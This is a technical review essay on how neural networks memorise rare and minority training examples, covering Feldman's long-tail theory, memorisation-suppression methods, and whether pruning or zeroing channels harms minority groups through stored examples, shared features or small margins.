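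### The cost of not fitting

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as gulls seen from below or ducks half hidden by reeds. Many are so rare that they appear once or never in the training set. Some labels are hard to predict until the learner has seen an example from the same subpopulation.

Suppose there are two labels and 1,000 training images. Half of all images come from 500 subpopulations that each make up one image in a thousand. The other half come from 500,000 subpopulations that each make up one in a million. These proportions are Feldman's, and the table works out what they imply for subpopulations that appear exactly once in training:

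| Frequency of subpopulation | Number seen once | Share of new images | Accuracy lost by guessing their labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 184 | 18.4% | 9.2 points |
| One in a million | 500 | 0.05% | 0.025 points |

A learner has to fit the 500 images to be sure of fitting the 184, because each of the 684 looks like nothing else in the training set and the learner can't distinguish which row it belongs to. If it could, it could ignore the 500 with almost no loss of accuracy.

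The general result is an inequality:

$$\text{err}(A) \;\ge\; \text{opt} \;+\; \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{number of once-seen examples that } A \text{ gets wrong}]$$

Here $\text{err}(A)$ is the average error of learning algorithm $A$ on new examples, and opt is the lowest error that any algorithm could achieve. Each once-seen training example that the algorithm fails to fit adds a charge $\tau_1$ to its error. The charge is

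$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

where $\alpha$ is the frequency of a subpopulation and $n$ is the number of training examples. This is the frequency one should expect a subpopulation to have after seeing it exactly once. In the example above it is about 0.00027. Guessing gets 342 of the 684 images wrong, which gives the same loss of about 9.2 points.

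Feldman also worked out a more realistic case, with 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. About 17% of the training examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. With two labels, guessing on these adds 4 percentage points to an unavoidable error of 8.5%.

Failing to fit examples seen only once adds almost no test error if no subpopulation has a frequency near $1/n$, even when the training set is full of such examples. It also adds less error when labels are unreliable. A wrong label is still worth fitting if it is the learner's best guess, as it may be for the only example of its kind. But if a meadowlark is mislabelled "waterbird", the training set still has many correctly labelled meadowlarks, so memorising the wrong label is unnecessary and may do harm. Li and colleagues caution that it is unclear how far theoretical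 results of this kind apply to typical datasets.

Limits on memorisation should reduce accuracy more for minority groups than for most others. In one of Feldman's calculations, an algorithm that can memorise each label only halfway loses 1.5 points of accuracy on a group with 50,000 examples and 3.5 points on an otherwise identical group with 10,000. Worst-group accuracy magnifies the effect, because one waterbird on land is 0.02% of the Waterbirds training set but 1.8% of its own group.

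### The assumption that matters for removal

Real photographs almost never repeat exactly, so fitting a training image is useful only if it also changes predictions on similar images. Feldman calls this coupling. Its strength, $\lambda_1$, ranges from 0 to 1, and the increase in expected error on new images from each unfitted example becomes $\lambda_1\tau_1$. If $\lambda_1$ is 1, the network treats an image seen once in training and similar unseen images alike, but if it is 0, the network could misclassify every such training image without becoming less accurate on new ones.

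Training a network and then deleting some of its neurons is itself a learning algorithm, so the inequality applies to the result. But deletion can change the coupling. If the deleted neurons affected only the training images, the edited network would misclassify those images and still classify their relatives correctly. So the theory doesn't rule out this outcome, which depends on whether a rare training image and its relatives rely on the same neurons.

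Feldman proves that coupling is strong for certain linear classifiers if different subpopulations are nearly orthogonal. Deep networks probably behave similarly, because they tend to give the same label to images that have similar representations in their last hidden layer, but nobody has proved this.

### Early measurements

Feldman and Zhang tested the theory in 2020, using the thousands of networks they had trained on random subsets of the data. The same networks allowed them to estimate influence, which is how much training on image $i$ raises the chance of classifying test image $j$ correctly:

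$$\text{infl}(i,j) = \Pr[h(x'_j)=y'_j \mid i \text{ in training}] - \Pr[h(x'_j)=y'_j \mid i \text{ left out}]$$

An influence of 0.3 could mean that the chance rises from 40% to 70%. An image's memorisation score is its influence on itself.

On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Retraining without them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for leaving out the same number of randomly chosen images. The memorised images were therefore more useful than average, although some were outliers or had wrong labels.

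Feldman and Zhang then looked for pairs in which a memorised training image had an influence of at least 0.15 on a test image of the same class. They found 1,641 pairs in ImageNet and 1,015 in CIFAR-100. Most of these test images depended on a single training image, as the theory predicts for rare subpopulations. In CIFAR-100, retraining without the training images in these pairs reduced overall test accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss.

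Near-duplicates and photographs from the same series explain some of this. CIFAR-100 has many of them, and they made up nearly all the pairs with an influence above 0.4. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs were similar-looking pictures from different sources.

These experiments left images out of training rather than deleting neurons from a finished network. A network that never sees an image can't learn any feature from it, whether private or shared. A version of the experiment that needs less compute gives some evidence about the inside of a network. Feldman and Zhang trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its features, and retrained only the last layer on subsets. Only 38 images then had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. The memorised images were evidently already close to others of their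 class in the features the network had learned, so most of the memorising must happen before the last layer.

### Suppressing memorisation during training

More recent work limits memorisation while the network trains. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) give every training image a second, random label. They train a small extra output layer to predict this label from the network's features. Only the extra layer learns from the random labels, so it can succeed only if the features happen to identify individual images. With 100,000 possible labels, the layer predicted about 70% correctly for a vision transformer trained on ImageNet.

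Becker and colleagues add a penalty to suppress memorisation. It pushes the features to make the extra layer fail. On the full ImageNet dataset, the penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%. On smaller portions of ImageNet the benefit disappeared, and on CIFAR-100 the penalty lowered test accuracy. The drop was smaller on a version of CIFAR-100 without duplicates between the training and test sets, so duplicates explain part of it.

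The experiment most relevant to minority examples used ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet in which some classes have very few training images. With the penalty on, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than about 80 images. Larger classes sometimes improved.

This result would be expected if rare classes need memorisation, but it has other possible explanations. The penalty was ten times as strong as the best setting on full ImageNet. In a control experiment on full ImageNet, Becker and colleagues reshuffled the random labels every epoch so that the penalty could no longer target memorisation. Strong penalties still lowered accuracy. They report no such control for ImageNet-LT, where general damage to the features might well hurt the smallest classes first.

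Their measure also differs from Feldman's, and the two had a correlation of only 0.08 across images on CIFAR-100. Theirs measures whether the features can identify an image, while Feldman's measures whether the network needed to train on that image to label it correctly. The features could identify an image of a gull in a forest, for example, even if the network could have labelled it from the bill without training on it. When Becker and colleagues applied the penalty to the last layer of a network trained on full ImageNet, memorisation increased in layers 2 to 6, so some of it had moved rather than disappeared.

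Example-tied dropout gives each training example its own memorising neurons, which can later be switched off. In the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, the network stopped fitting about 4,800 wrong labels when these neurons were switched off. It also stopped fitting about 4,100 correctly labelled training images, and those that the researchers examined were mostly ambiguous or unusual.

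This is the same problem as with the 184 and the 500, since the memorising neurons held useful exceptions as well as useless ones. It is harder to say whether the network's predictions on new images got worse. Average test accuracy rose, probably because the wrong labels had been lowering it. Accuracy may still have fallen on new images that resemble the unusual ones, but finding out would require separate test results for those images.

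### Combining rare features

A memorised example can also help with inputs that don't closely resemble it. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, study tasks whose answer is a sum of contributions from several features.

Suppose a network learns to add up three handwritten symbols. It has already learned the ordinary digits, and one training example shows a 2, a 5 and an unfamiliar symbol, with a total of 16. Fitting that example exactly means learning that the symbol is worth 9. Another example shows a 1, a 3 and a second unfamiliar symbol, with a total of 12, so that symbol is worth 8. The network can now add the two symbols and a 4 to get 21, although no training example contained both symbols. If it had treated the first example as an outlier and predicted a total of 12 instead of 16, it would have valued the first symbol at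 5 and been off by 4 wherever that symbol appeared.

Zhou and colleagues prove a version of this view for linear models with many more features than training examples. When feature frequencies fall off quickly enough, most training examples contain at most one rare feature. The model can learn the common features from other examples, then estimate the rare feature's contribution from what remains of the label. If the labels have noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error on a combination of $t$ features that each appeared once in training is at most about $\sigma^2 t$.

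They found similar behaviour in small image networks trained to add digits. They mixed in characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets, and showed the networks each kind of character only once. Networks that fitted these examples could handle new sums containing two such characters. Networks with a strong penalty on large weights, which stopped them from memorising, did much worse. So did networks that took all three pictures in a sum as a single input, so the benefit depends on an architecture that processes the pictures separately.

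In the linear model, each rare feature has its own weight. Setting that weight to zero would leave the common features undisturbed, but the model would also be wrong on every new combination that includes the rare feature, because the same weight is both a memory of one training example and a generalising feature.

### Rules and unrelated facts

Memorising some examples does not help a network with any others. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, analyse this case mathematically. In their model, most training labels follow a simple rule, and a fraction $\varepsilon$ are random. The learner has to apply the rule to new inputs and also recall the random labels, which represent facts.

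A linear classifier can't both recall facts and generalise well, however strong its penalty on large weights, but much wider models can. When facts made up 10% of the training data, a model based on ReLU neurons recalled them almost perfectly and still generalised well. Its lowest error on new inputs was 20.3%, close to the theoretical minimum of 20.1%, although the setting with the lowest error may not be the one with the best recall. A model based on another common type of neuron didn't do both at once. In experiments on CIFAR-10, deeper networks that learned their own features had less of a trade-off than models with fixed features.

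The ReLU model succeeds because its response to an input has a linear part that can follow the rule and a nonlinear part that can store the facts. For ReLU, the strengths of these parts, $\mu_1^2$ and $\mu_\star^2$, are 0.25 and about 0.09, so the linear part accounts for about 73% of the variation in each neuron's output and the nonlinear part for about 27%.

In this model, the facts and the generalising features lie in different directions, but every neuron carries some of both, so deleting a neuron removes part of each. This happens even though the facts contribute nothing to generalisation, which should make this the easiest case for removal.

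### When a memory takes the place of a feature

Bayat and colleagues argue the opposite, that memorising minority examples keeps a network from learning to generalise to others like them. They adapt Sagawa and colleagues' toy model, which has a core feature, a spurious feature and private noise. In their simulation, the core feature determines the label, and the spurious feature agrees with the label in 90% of training examples. The spurious feature is stronger, so the network learns it first.

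Without private noise, the network can then fit the minority examples only by using the core feature, and it generalises well. With enough noise, it can instead memorise those examples one by one. Its training accuracy is perfect in both cases.

They prove this for a linear classifier with a very large training set and a very weak penalty on large weights. If the private noise has many dimensions and the spurious feature is strong enough, the classifier's predictions almost always follow the spurious feature, so it gets nearly every new minority example wrong. Without private noise, it gets nearly every new example right.

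The reason is that, under the usual classification loss, an example's pull on the weights is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label. A gull in a forest with $p = 0.05$ has a pull of 0.95. Once the network has memorised it and $p$ has risen to 0.99, the pull is 0.01, about a hundredth of what it was.

Their remedy, memorization-aware training, uses predictions from networks that did not train on the example in question. It works as follows:

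1. Train two auxiliary networks, each on a random half of the data, in a way that encourages them to rely on spurious features.
2. For each training example, take the prediction of the network that never saw it, and correct the probabilities for that network's typical mistakes.
3. Train the main network with the logarithms of these probabilities added to its class scores.
4. After training, use the main network's own scores alone.

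Suppose the auxiliary network gives a gull in a forest a 10% chance of being a waterbird. Step 3 then subtracts 2.2 from the waterbird score's lead over the other class. To reach 90% confidence in "waterbird" during training, the main network needs a lead of 4.4 in its own scores instead of 2.2. For a gull on the sea with an auxiliary prediction of 90%, it needs no lead. Because the auxiliary prediction already accounts for the background, the main network gains little by learning it again, and training pushes it more towards learning about bills.

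Bayat and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 88.1% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 90.5% on CelebA, using group labels only to choose settings. Average accuracy fell by about 7 points on Waterbirds and 3 on CelebA. Some other methods did slightly better on the worst group in Waterbirds.

Estimated memorisation scores also fell, and the scores of minority and majority images became more alike. This fits the proposed mechanism, but the same would happen if the method taught the network about bills in some other way. A network that can classify a gull without having trained on it has a low memorisation score by definition. The simulation with and without private noise is better evidence about cause and effect because it changes only the opportunity to memorise, but nobody can remove the private details of real photographs in the same way.

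Bayat and colleagues accept that memorisation is sometimes harmless or even essential. In a simple regression task, their model learned the true pattern and used the noise unique to each example only to absorb errors in the labels. When they made that noise ten times larger, the model learned the pattern only partly and relied on memorising for the rest.

### Which comparison applies to a deleted neuron

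The two arguments are compatible because Feldman compares memorising an example with leaving it unfitted, while Bayat and colleagues compare it with fitting the example through a better feature.

Feldman's argument applies when the rest of the data gives little clue to an example's label, the label is probably right, and similar examples will turn up later. An odd-looking species with one training photograph would meet these conditions. Bayat and colleagues' argument applies when the network could have learned a shared feature, but a spurious feature already classifies the majority correctly and the exceptions have enough unique detail to be memorised. Most waterbirds on land probably fit this second argument better, since their bills look the same as those of the 1,057 waterbirds on water.

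Feldman's comparison is usually the relevant one for deletion after training. Zeroing a neuron that holds the memory of a gull in a forest raises the network's loss on that gull again, but the network doesn't learn about bills unless it trains further. So even if memorising did all the harm that Bayat and colleagues describe, deleting the memory would not undo it. The deletion could still improve accuracy on new images if the memory was interfering with features the network had already learned, as in the networks that learned modular addition despite wrong labels.

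Now suppose the same neuron raises the "waterbird" score for that gull and for similar gulls the network has never seen. Zeroing it lowers the score for all of them, and the network then classifies those with small margins as landbirds. A better method of ranking neurons wouldn't help, because it would still keep or delete whole neurons. Removing only a direction would help if the training gull and the similar gulls used different parts of the neuron's output. If they use the same part, as the once-seen symbols do in the adding task, the network has no separate memory of the training gull to remove.

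## What a drop in accuracy after pruning or added noise shows

Suppose researchers zero a neuron, and the network then misclassifies six training images of waterbirds on land that it used to get right. The neuron may have stored those six images. It may instead have computed a feature that many waterbirds on land share, in which case the network should also get worse at classifying new images of them. Or the neuron may have had no special connection with waterbirds on land, and the margins on those six predictions may have been so small that any disturbance of that size would have flipped them.

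Small margins can cause the whole drop in accuracy, even if the neuron stored none of the images. As with the two gulls described earlier, a disturbance of 0.5 flips the prediction for an image with a margin of 0.2 but not for one with a margin of 3. If 8 of the 56 waterbirds on land have margins below 0.5, but only 10 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water do, accuracy falls by 14 points in the first group and 1 point in the second.

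The three explanations differ in what they predict for other images and other neurons:

| | The neuron stored individual examples | The neuron computed a shared feature | The predictions had small margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority training examples | Large drop | Large drop | Large drop |
| New minority examples | Little change | Similar drop | Many flips if margins are also small, though gains and losses may cancel |
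| Majority examples with the same margins | Little change | Little change, unless they use the feature too | Similar drop |
| Random neurons of equal size | Much smaller drop | Much smaller drop | Similar drop |

The third row needs a comparison matched on margin, such as a waterbird on land with a margin of 0.2 against a majority image with the same margin.

All three explanations predict a large drop in accuracy on minority training examples, so that drop alone can't show which is right. They can also be true together. One neuron might store part of the information a network uses to classify a gull in a forest, while the network's margin on that gull is so small that zeroing a dozen other neurons would also change the prediction.

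### Why minority margins tend to be small

A network can have smaller margins on minority images without memorising anything. Suppose a gull's bill adds 3 to the margin for "waterbird", a water background adds 2, and a land background subtracts 2. The margin is then 5 for a gull on the sea and 1 for a gull in a forest. The network classifies both correctly, and would do the same for new gulls, but a disturbance of 1.5 could change the answer only for the gull in the forest.

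Ordinary training can leave margins unequal in this way. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) analyses a linear task with one stable feature and one shortcut. Ordinary training tends towards a max-margin classifier, which requires only the smallest margin to reach a certain level, so the others can be much larger. Such a classifier can rely on the shortcut, whereas one with equal margins on all examples would depend only on the stable feature.

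Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, worked out how margins turn a disturbance into changed answers. The study used 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 language models, and compared each copy's choice of next token with the original's. For small disturbances,

$$\text{share of answers that change} \;\approx\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho(0)\,\mathbb{E}|\Delta g|$$

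Here $\Delta g$ is the change in an answer's margin, and $\rho(0)$ is the density of margins just above zero. The factor of one half is included because only a shift towards zero can flip an answer, and among answers with small margins, a median of 50.4% of the shifts were towards zero.

If the same formula held for image groups, a disturbance with an average shift of 0.5 would change 5% of answers in a group with a density of 0.2. The same disturbance would change 0.5% of answers in a group with a density of 0.02.

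Felicio also compared compression with random noise in the weights. For the same overall change in a model's predictions, compression moved the margins by 0.915 to 1.005 times as much as noise did. The compression methods use very different criteria for what to remove, so this is some evidence that they don't single out particular answers. Zeroing one channel may behave differently, because it is a much more specific change than compressing a whole model.

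### What pruned networks lose

Most of the evidence on unequal harm comes from studies that remove a large share of a network's weights to make it smaller. Hooker et al. found in 2019 that this hurts rare and unusual examples most. They also tested whether the change in accuracy on each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes differed from the network's average change. It differed for 68 classes after they removed 30% of the weights, for 170 after 50%, for 372 after 70% and for 637 after 90%. Some of these classes did better than average, but the typical loss was far larger than the typical gain.

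The CelebA results fit the margin explanation well. With 90% of the weights removed, the networks' most common answer changed for about 16% of the test photographs. Unpruned networks were right on only 50.4% of a sample of those photographs, compared with 94.1% of all test photographs. CelebA's labels are yes-or-no attributes, so 50.4% is about what random guessing would achieve. Either pruning corrected nearly as many of these answers as it spoiled, or the unpruned networks already disagreed with one another about them; small margins could cause either one.

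Memorised training examples can't directly explain a drop in accuracy on test images. But Hooker et al. removed weights gradually during training, so their pruned networks could also have learned different features. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to what a network loses when someone deletes part of it after training.

Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, trained five unpruned ResNet-18 networks on CelebA, and five more at each of several levels of pruning between 80% and 99.5%. The unpruned networks were much more likely to be unsure (a predicted probability between 10% and 90%) about photographs whose most common answer changed with pruning than about other photographs.

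They also measured bias, meaning how far a network exaggerates the links between an attribute and traits such as sex or age. Bias increased little until they had removed 90 to 95% of the weights. With up to 90% removed, adjusting one decision threshold per attribute, without using those traits, almost eliminated the effect of bias. This suggests that much of the problem came from scores falling on the wrong side of a threshold, and that the pruned networks still had most of the information they needed.

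### Gradients and distance from the boundary

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, give a mathematical reason for unequal harm. If pruning changes the weights by $\Delta\theta$, the average loss on group $a$ rises by at most about

$$\lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda_a\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2$$

where $g_a$ is the gradient of the group's loss and $\lambda_a$ is the loss's largest curvature in any direction.

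Both terms tend to be larger for a minority group. If training has reached a minimum, the gradients of all the images add up to zero, so the gradients of the few images in a small group must cancel those of the many outside it. In Waterbirds, the average gradient of the 56 waterbirds on land would have to be about 85 times as long as that of the other 4,739 images. The curvature depends partly on $p(1-p)$, which, as in the curvature method, is largest for images near the decision boundary, where the network is unsure.

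The bound depends on how much pruning changes the weights, not on which neurons it removes or what they did, so it allows more harm to the minority from any removal of a given size. But it's only an upper limit. The actual harm could be much smaller, and some neurons could still matter far more than others of the same size.

The argument about gradients also weakens one method for finding critical neurons, which is to look for channels with large gradients on a minority group. Such a group will have large gradients because it is small and badly fitted, whatever the neurons store, so the gradients are weak evidence that those channels store the group's examples.

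Tran and colleagues tested their explanation on UTKFace, a set of face photographs. They trained ResNet-18 networks to classify ethnicity, removed the smallest weights, and averaged the results over ten repetitions. As they removed more weights, accuracy hardly changed or rose for the largest group (42% of the data) but dropped sharply for the smallest (7%). The smallest group already had lower accuracy and larger gradients before pruning.

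That experiment can't separate the effect of group size from the effects of other factors that vary with it. The groups were also the classes, so it tested rare classes, not exceptions within a class. In another test, Tran and colleagues trained networks to have similar losses across age groups, both before and after pruning. With 90% of the weights removed, the gap between the best and worst groups fell from 13.4 to 7.3 points, but overall accuracy also fell, from 55.9% to 48.4%. Equalising losses tends to equalise distances from the decision boundary, but it could also have improved the network's features for the groups it did worst on.

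### Rare diseases and random pruning

A September 2026 study by Khalid, Saleem and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, comes closer to the random-neuron comparison. It used two collections of medical images in which some classes are very rare:

| | Chest X-rays | Skin images |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 78,506 | 21,532 |
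| Classes | 20 | 8 |
| Images in the most common class | 44,625 | 10,944 |
| Images in the rarest class | 88 | 203 |

They trained two kinds of network, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, and pruned them by four methods. With each method they removed from 0 to 95% of the weights, in steps of five percentage points, and repeated every setting with three random seeds. Performance on rarer classes generally fell earlier and further under all four methods, including one that removed weights at random.

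So the unequal harm doesn't require a method that targets critical weights. The margin explanation predicts this, but so does one from Khalid et al., who suggest that networks learn several overlapping features for common diseases and fewer for rare ones, so random damage is more likely to destroy a feature needed to recognise a rare disease. They didn't measure margins, which might have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

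Pruning also removed far more weights than zeroing a few channels would. Five percent of a ResNet-50's 25.6 million weights is about 1.3 million, whereas three channels with 2,304 weights each have fewer than 7,000 in total.

The performance measure, average precision, probably accounts for some of the pattern as well. It depends on how many false alarms rank above the true cases. Suppose pruning moves 1% of the negative X-rays for a class above all its true cases. The rarest condition has 55 true cases among the 21,081 test images, so finding all of them would now bring in about 210 false alarms, and only 21% of the flagged images would be true cases. For the most common label, which has 8,015 true cases, the figure would be 98%. Average precision could therefore fall much further for the rare classes even if pruning disturbed every class equally.

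### The Waterbirds result in images

You et al. traced minority examples to a few channels by zeroing the largest ones in a trained network. Because the minority groups are so small, the results are easier to judge as numbers of images. The test set has 2,255 landbirds on water and 642 waterbirds on land, according to *Out of Spuriousity* (2024), and the same numbers of each kind of bird on the usual background. The table converts the changes in accuracy from the magnitude ranking into net numbers of images:

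| Group | Training images | Changed after zeroing 1, 2 and 3 channels | Test images | Changed after zeroing 1, 2 and 3 channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 35, 20, 33 | 2,255 | 21, 34, 40 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 9, 6, 3 | 2,255 | 20, 56, 49 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 2, 4, 6 | 642 | 8, 2, 2 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 4, 2, 3 | 642 | 1, 4, 1 |

The largest change in accuracy for a minority group here was 10.72%, or six pictures of waterbirds on land. With the gradient ranking, the largest change was 11.96%, or 22 pictures of landbirds on water.

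Zeroing the three largest channels changed the number of correctly classified training images by nine in the two minority groups combined, and by 33 among landbirds on land. Those 33 images are under 1% of their group, so the minority groups were still more sensitive. But channels that only stored minority examples would not have affected landbirds on land, so these channels are evidently also used to classify majority examples.

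Nearly all the changes in accuracy correspond to whole numbers of images, so they probably come from a single trained network, even though You and colleagues say they averaged their tracing experiments over ten runs. Zeroing the same channels in the same network gives the same result every time, so repeating it would not show whether another network behaves similarly.

Before any pruning, the network had fitted only 48% of the landbirds on water and 70% of the waterbirds on land, so many images in these groups probably lay near the decision boundary, with small margins. The network could also have been confidently right about some images and confidently wrong about the rest, but this seems less likely.

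The magnitude ranking is another reason to doubt that these channels store minority examples. The ranking doesn't depend on group membership or on any image, so it would be a surprising coincidence if it picked out the channels that store those examples. The margin explanation doesn't require this coincidence, because deleting the largest channels is a large disturbance and the minority predictions are the easiest to flip.

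The coincidence is more surprising given how the network was trained. You et al. started from a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, then trained it on Waterbirds with a low learning rate, so the largest channels were probably among the largest before the Waterbirds training. That training could still have caused them to store memorised examples, but their size is unlikely to be a sign of it.

### Flips that cancel

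A net change in accuracy can also hide a much larger number of changed answers. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* that when language models were compressed, many answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, even when overall accuracy stayed about the same.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, made 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The median share of questions on which correctness changed was about five times the median net change in accuracy. Accuracy was identical in 145 of the comparisons, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right. In a separate experiment on school mathematics problems, two compressed versions of the same model differed by only 0.58 points, even though 9.1% of the answers changed from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right.

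The same could have happened in Waterbirds. The network initially misclassified 17 waterbirds on land in the training set, so a net loss of six might mean that six became wrong, or that 12 became wrong and six others became right. On the test set, it initially classified 366 waterbirds on land correctly and 276 incorrectly, so a net change of two could come from two changed answers or more than a hundred. You et al. report only the net figures, so we can't tell how many answers changed.

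The June 2025 text, which has the same title as the *Nature Communications* version, also lacks the two controls that would test the margin explanation most directly: a comparison with random channels of equal size and a comparison with majority images of equal margin. Replacing the chosen channels with random weights isn't a substitute, because it damages the same channels in a different way.

Designing a random control for the three largest channels would take some thought, since no other channels are as large. One could zero several slightly smaller channels until the total change in the weights was the same, and repeat this with many different sets of channels.

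### How far the test results favour storage

A good counterargument is that accuracy changed much less on new minority images than on training images. Zeroing the three largest channels made the model classify six fewer of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land correctly. Among 642 new images of waterbirds on land, the number classified correctly changed by two, rather than the roughly 69 expected if they had been equally affected.

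This is strong evidence that the deletion did not remove a feature that waterbirds on land generally share, at least in this network. It is also evidence against the simplest version of the margin explanation, in which the deletion lowers every waterbird's score, because the network would then have misclassified many new waterbirds on land as well.

Another of You et al.'s experiments supports the same conclusion. When they replaced the largest channel with small random weights, training accuracy fell by 7.0 points for landbirds on water and by 2.2 for waterbirds on land. Both groups also lost accuracy when they replaced three channels. If the main effect had been to push every image towards the same label, one minority group should have gained accuracy while the other lost it.

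A more complicated version of the margin explanation survives. Suppose the deletion moves margins by 0.5 in either direction, half of them up and half down. The network then loses half of the images that were just on the right side of the boundary and gains half of those that were just on the wrong side. For waterbirds on land, the counts could look like this:

| | Correct, margin below 0.5 | Wrong by less than 0.5 | Lost | Gained | Net loss |
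|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 14 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Test | 60 | 56 | 30 | 28 | 2 |

These numbers are invented, but they reproduce both results without any storage in the deleted channels. They require training images to be much more common just above the boundary than just below it. Some imbalance is plausible because training directly pushes training images, but not test images, towards the correct side. But 14 of the 39 correct training images would have to be within 0.5 of the boundary, compared with only two of the 17 wrong ones. That is quite a strong assumption, and measuring the network's margins would test it.

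Even in this version, the network has memorised something, since many of the 14 images would be just on the correct side of the decision boundary only because the network trained on them. But that memory could be anywhere in the network, and deleting the largest channels would change the predictions for some of these images simply by disturbing the network's output.

The evidence that the channels store individual training examples is weaker for landbirds on water. When You et al. zeroed one channel, training accuracy changed much more than test accuracy, as expected if the channel stored training examples. But when they zeroed three, training accuracy changed slightly less than test accuracy.

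I expect that matching examples by margin would account for much of the difference between minority and majority groups, but perhaps not all of the difference between training and test images of waterbirds on land.

### Why added noise did less

You et al. also added random noise to the original weights of the chosen channels. With the gradient ranking and the smallest amount of noise, the model misclassified, on average, at most half an image more among the 56 waterbirds on land and one and a half more among the 184 landbirds on water. With four times as much noise on three channels, these increases were still only about one and three images, respectively.

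Such small losses don't favour any of the three explanations, because the noise was probably a much smaller disturbance than deletion. In a channel with 2,304 weights, noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 has a length of about 0.005 × √2304 = 0.24. Deleting the channel changes the weights by the channel's whole length, which You and colleagues don't report. Whether the cause is a stored example, a shared feature or a small margin, a small disturbance should reduce accuracy less than a large one. A fair comparison would use noise with the same length as the channel's weights.

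With the larger amount of noise, accuracy on the minority groups again changed more on training images than on new ones. This is consistent with the storage explanation, but the difference depends on those few training images. Random noise also raises some margins and lowers others, so gains and losses could cancel out on the test set here too.

The results for noise in the largest channels are harder to interpret. When You et al. added the smallest amount of noise to one, two and three channels, the model classified about two, four and five fewer waterbirds on land correctly. Deleting the same channels changed the count by two, four and six. If those figures are right, leaving the original weights in place made almost no difference, which would be odd if deletion worked by erasing stored images. Fragile predictions would explain it more easily. However, You et al. describe the effects of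 noise as much smaller than those of deletion, which doesn't match these figures, so the results may be mislabelled.

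## Whether minority examples are stored one by one or through shared features

The ablation results on Waterbirds leave it unclear whether critical neurons store individual pictures or compute a feature the pictures share. Most of the direct evidence for storage comes from mislabelled examples, which have hardly any features in common.

Waterbirds on land share a feature, their bills, that a network could use to fit most of them. Findings about mislabelled frogs may therefore not hold for these birds. This kind of difference mattered a lot in language models, where an ablation method removed random strings well but did worse on natural stories.

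### Resetting one layer at a time

*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* describes an experiment in which researchers reset one layer of a network and retrained it on typical images. Whichever layer they reset, the network at some point classified all the atypical images correctly again. Images counted as atypical if their consistency score was below 0.5. This score estimates how likely a network is to classify an image correctly without having trained on it.

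Good features learned from typical images probably can't explain all of this. A network trained without these atypical images would get most of them wrong, according to the consistency score. So the layers that stayed fixed must have held something learned from the atypical images, and no single layer was needed to store it.

Memorisation of atypical images is harder to localise than memorisation of wrong labels because the ordinary evidence for a class supports an atypical image's label. To classify a frog as a truck, a network needs something that overrides its evidence for "frog". If one layer supplied that override, retraining the layer on correctly labelled images should not restore it, and the changed prediction would identify the layer. An odd-looking frog with the right label needs only some extra support for "frog". Retraining any layer on typical frogs restores part of that support,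 so a layer that held some of the memory can look unnecessary.

The test also cannot show that a layer was necessary. If the network recovers, it did not need the old version of the layer, but if it doesn't, retraining may just have led to a different solution. In one run on MNIST, the network gave more than 70% of the mislabelled images their wrong labels partway through retraining, but fewer than 10% at the end. The two layers that seemed to matter for wrong labels may therefore not have been necessary either, which makes the contrast with atypical images less certain.

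The same researchers compared the gradients, or pulls on the weights, from different images during training. The total gradient from the mislabelled 10% was about as large as that from the other 90% and pointed in nearly the opposite direction. The total gradient from atypical images was also about as large as that from the far more numerous typical ones. Some of this similarity arises only because the gradients of all the images nearly cancel near a minimum, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that networks treat the two kinds of image alike.

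They did not repeat their neuron-by-neuron search on atypical images. Nanfack and Belilovsky ran the closest equivalent, a search on images of blond men, and needed to remove fewer neurons to flip the model's predictions on these than on images of other people.

### A few neurons for a rare feature

A neuron could be critical for a minority group without storing any example. The theory of contrastive learning by Liao and colleagues describes how this might come about. In their data model, each input is a sequence of tokens of the form

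$$x = Mz + \xi$$

The columns of $M$ are $d$ orthogonal features, $z$ lists how strongly each feature is present, and $\xi$ is random noise. Most entries of $z$ are zero, and the entries for rare features are nonzero less often. Training uses pairs of inputs that share features but have different noise. The network learns to give paired inputs similar outputs and unrelated inputs different ones, so it does best by responding to the features and ignoring the noise.

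At first, the neurons grow in the directions of all the features, faster for common ones. A few "lucky" neurons then specialise in a single feature, while the others learn mixtures. If there are $m$ neurons, the number that specialise in any given feature is at least on the order of

$$m \cdot d^{-(\varepsilon_{\max}/\varepsilon_{\min})^2}$$

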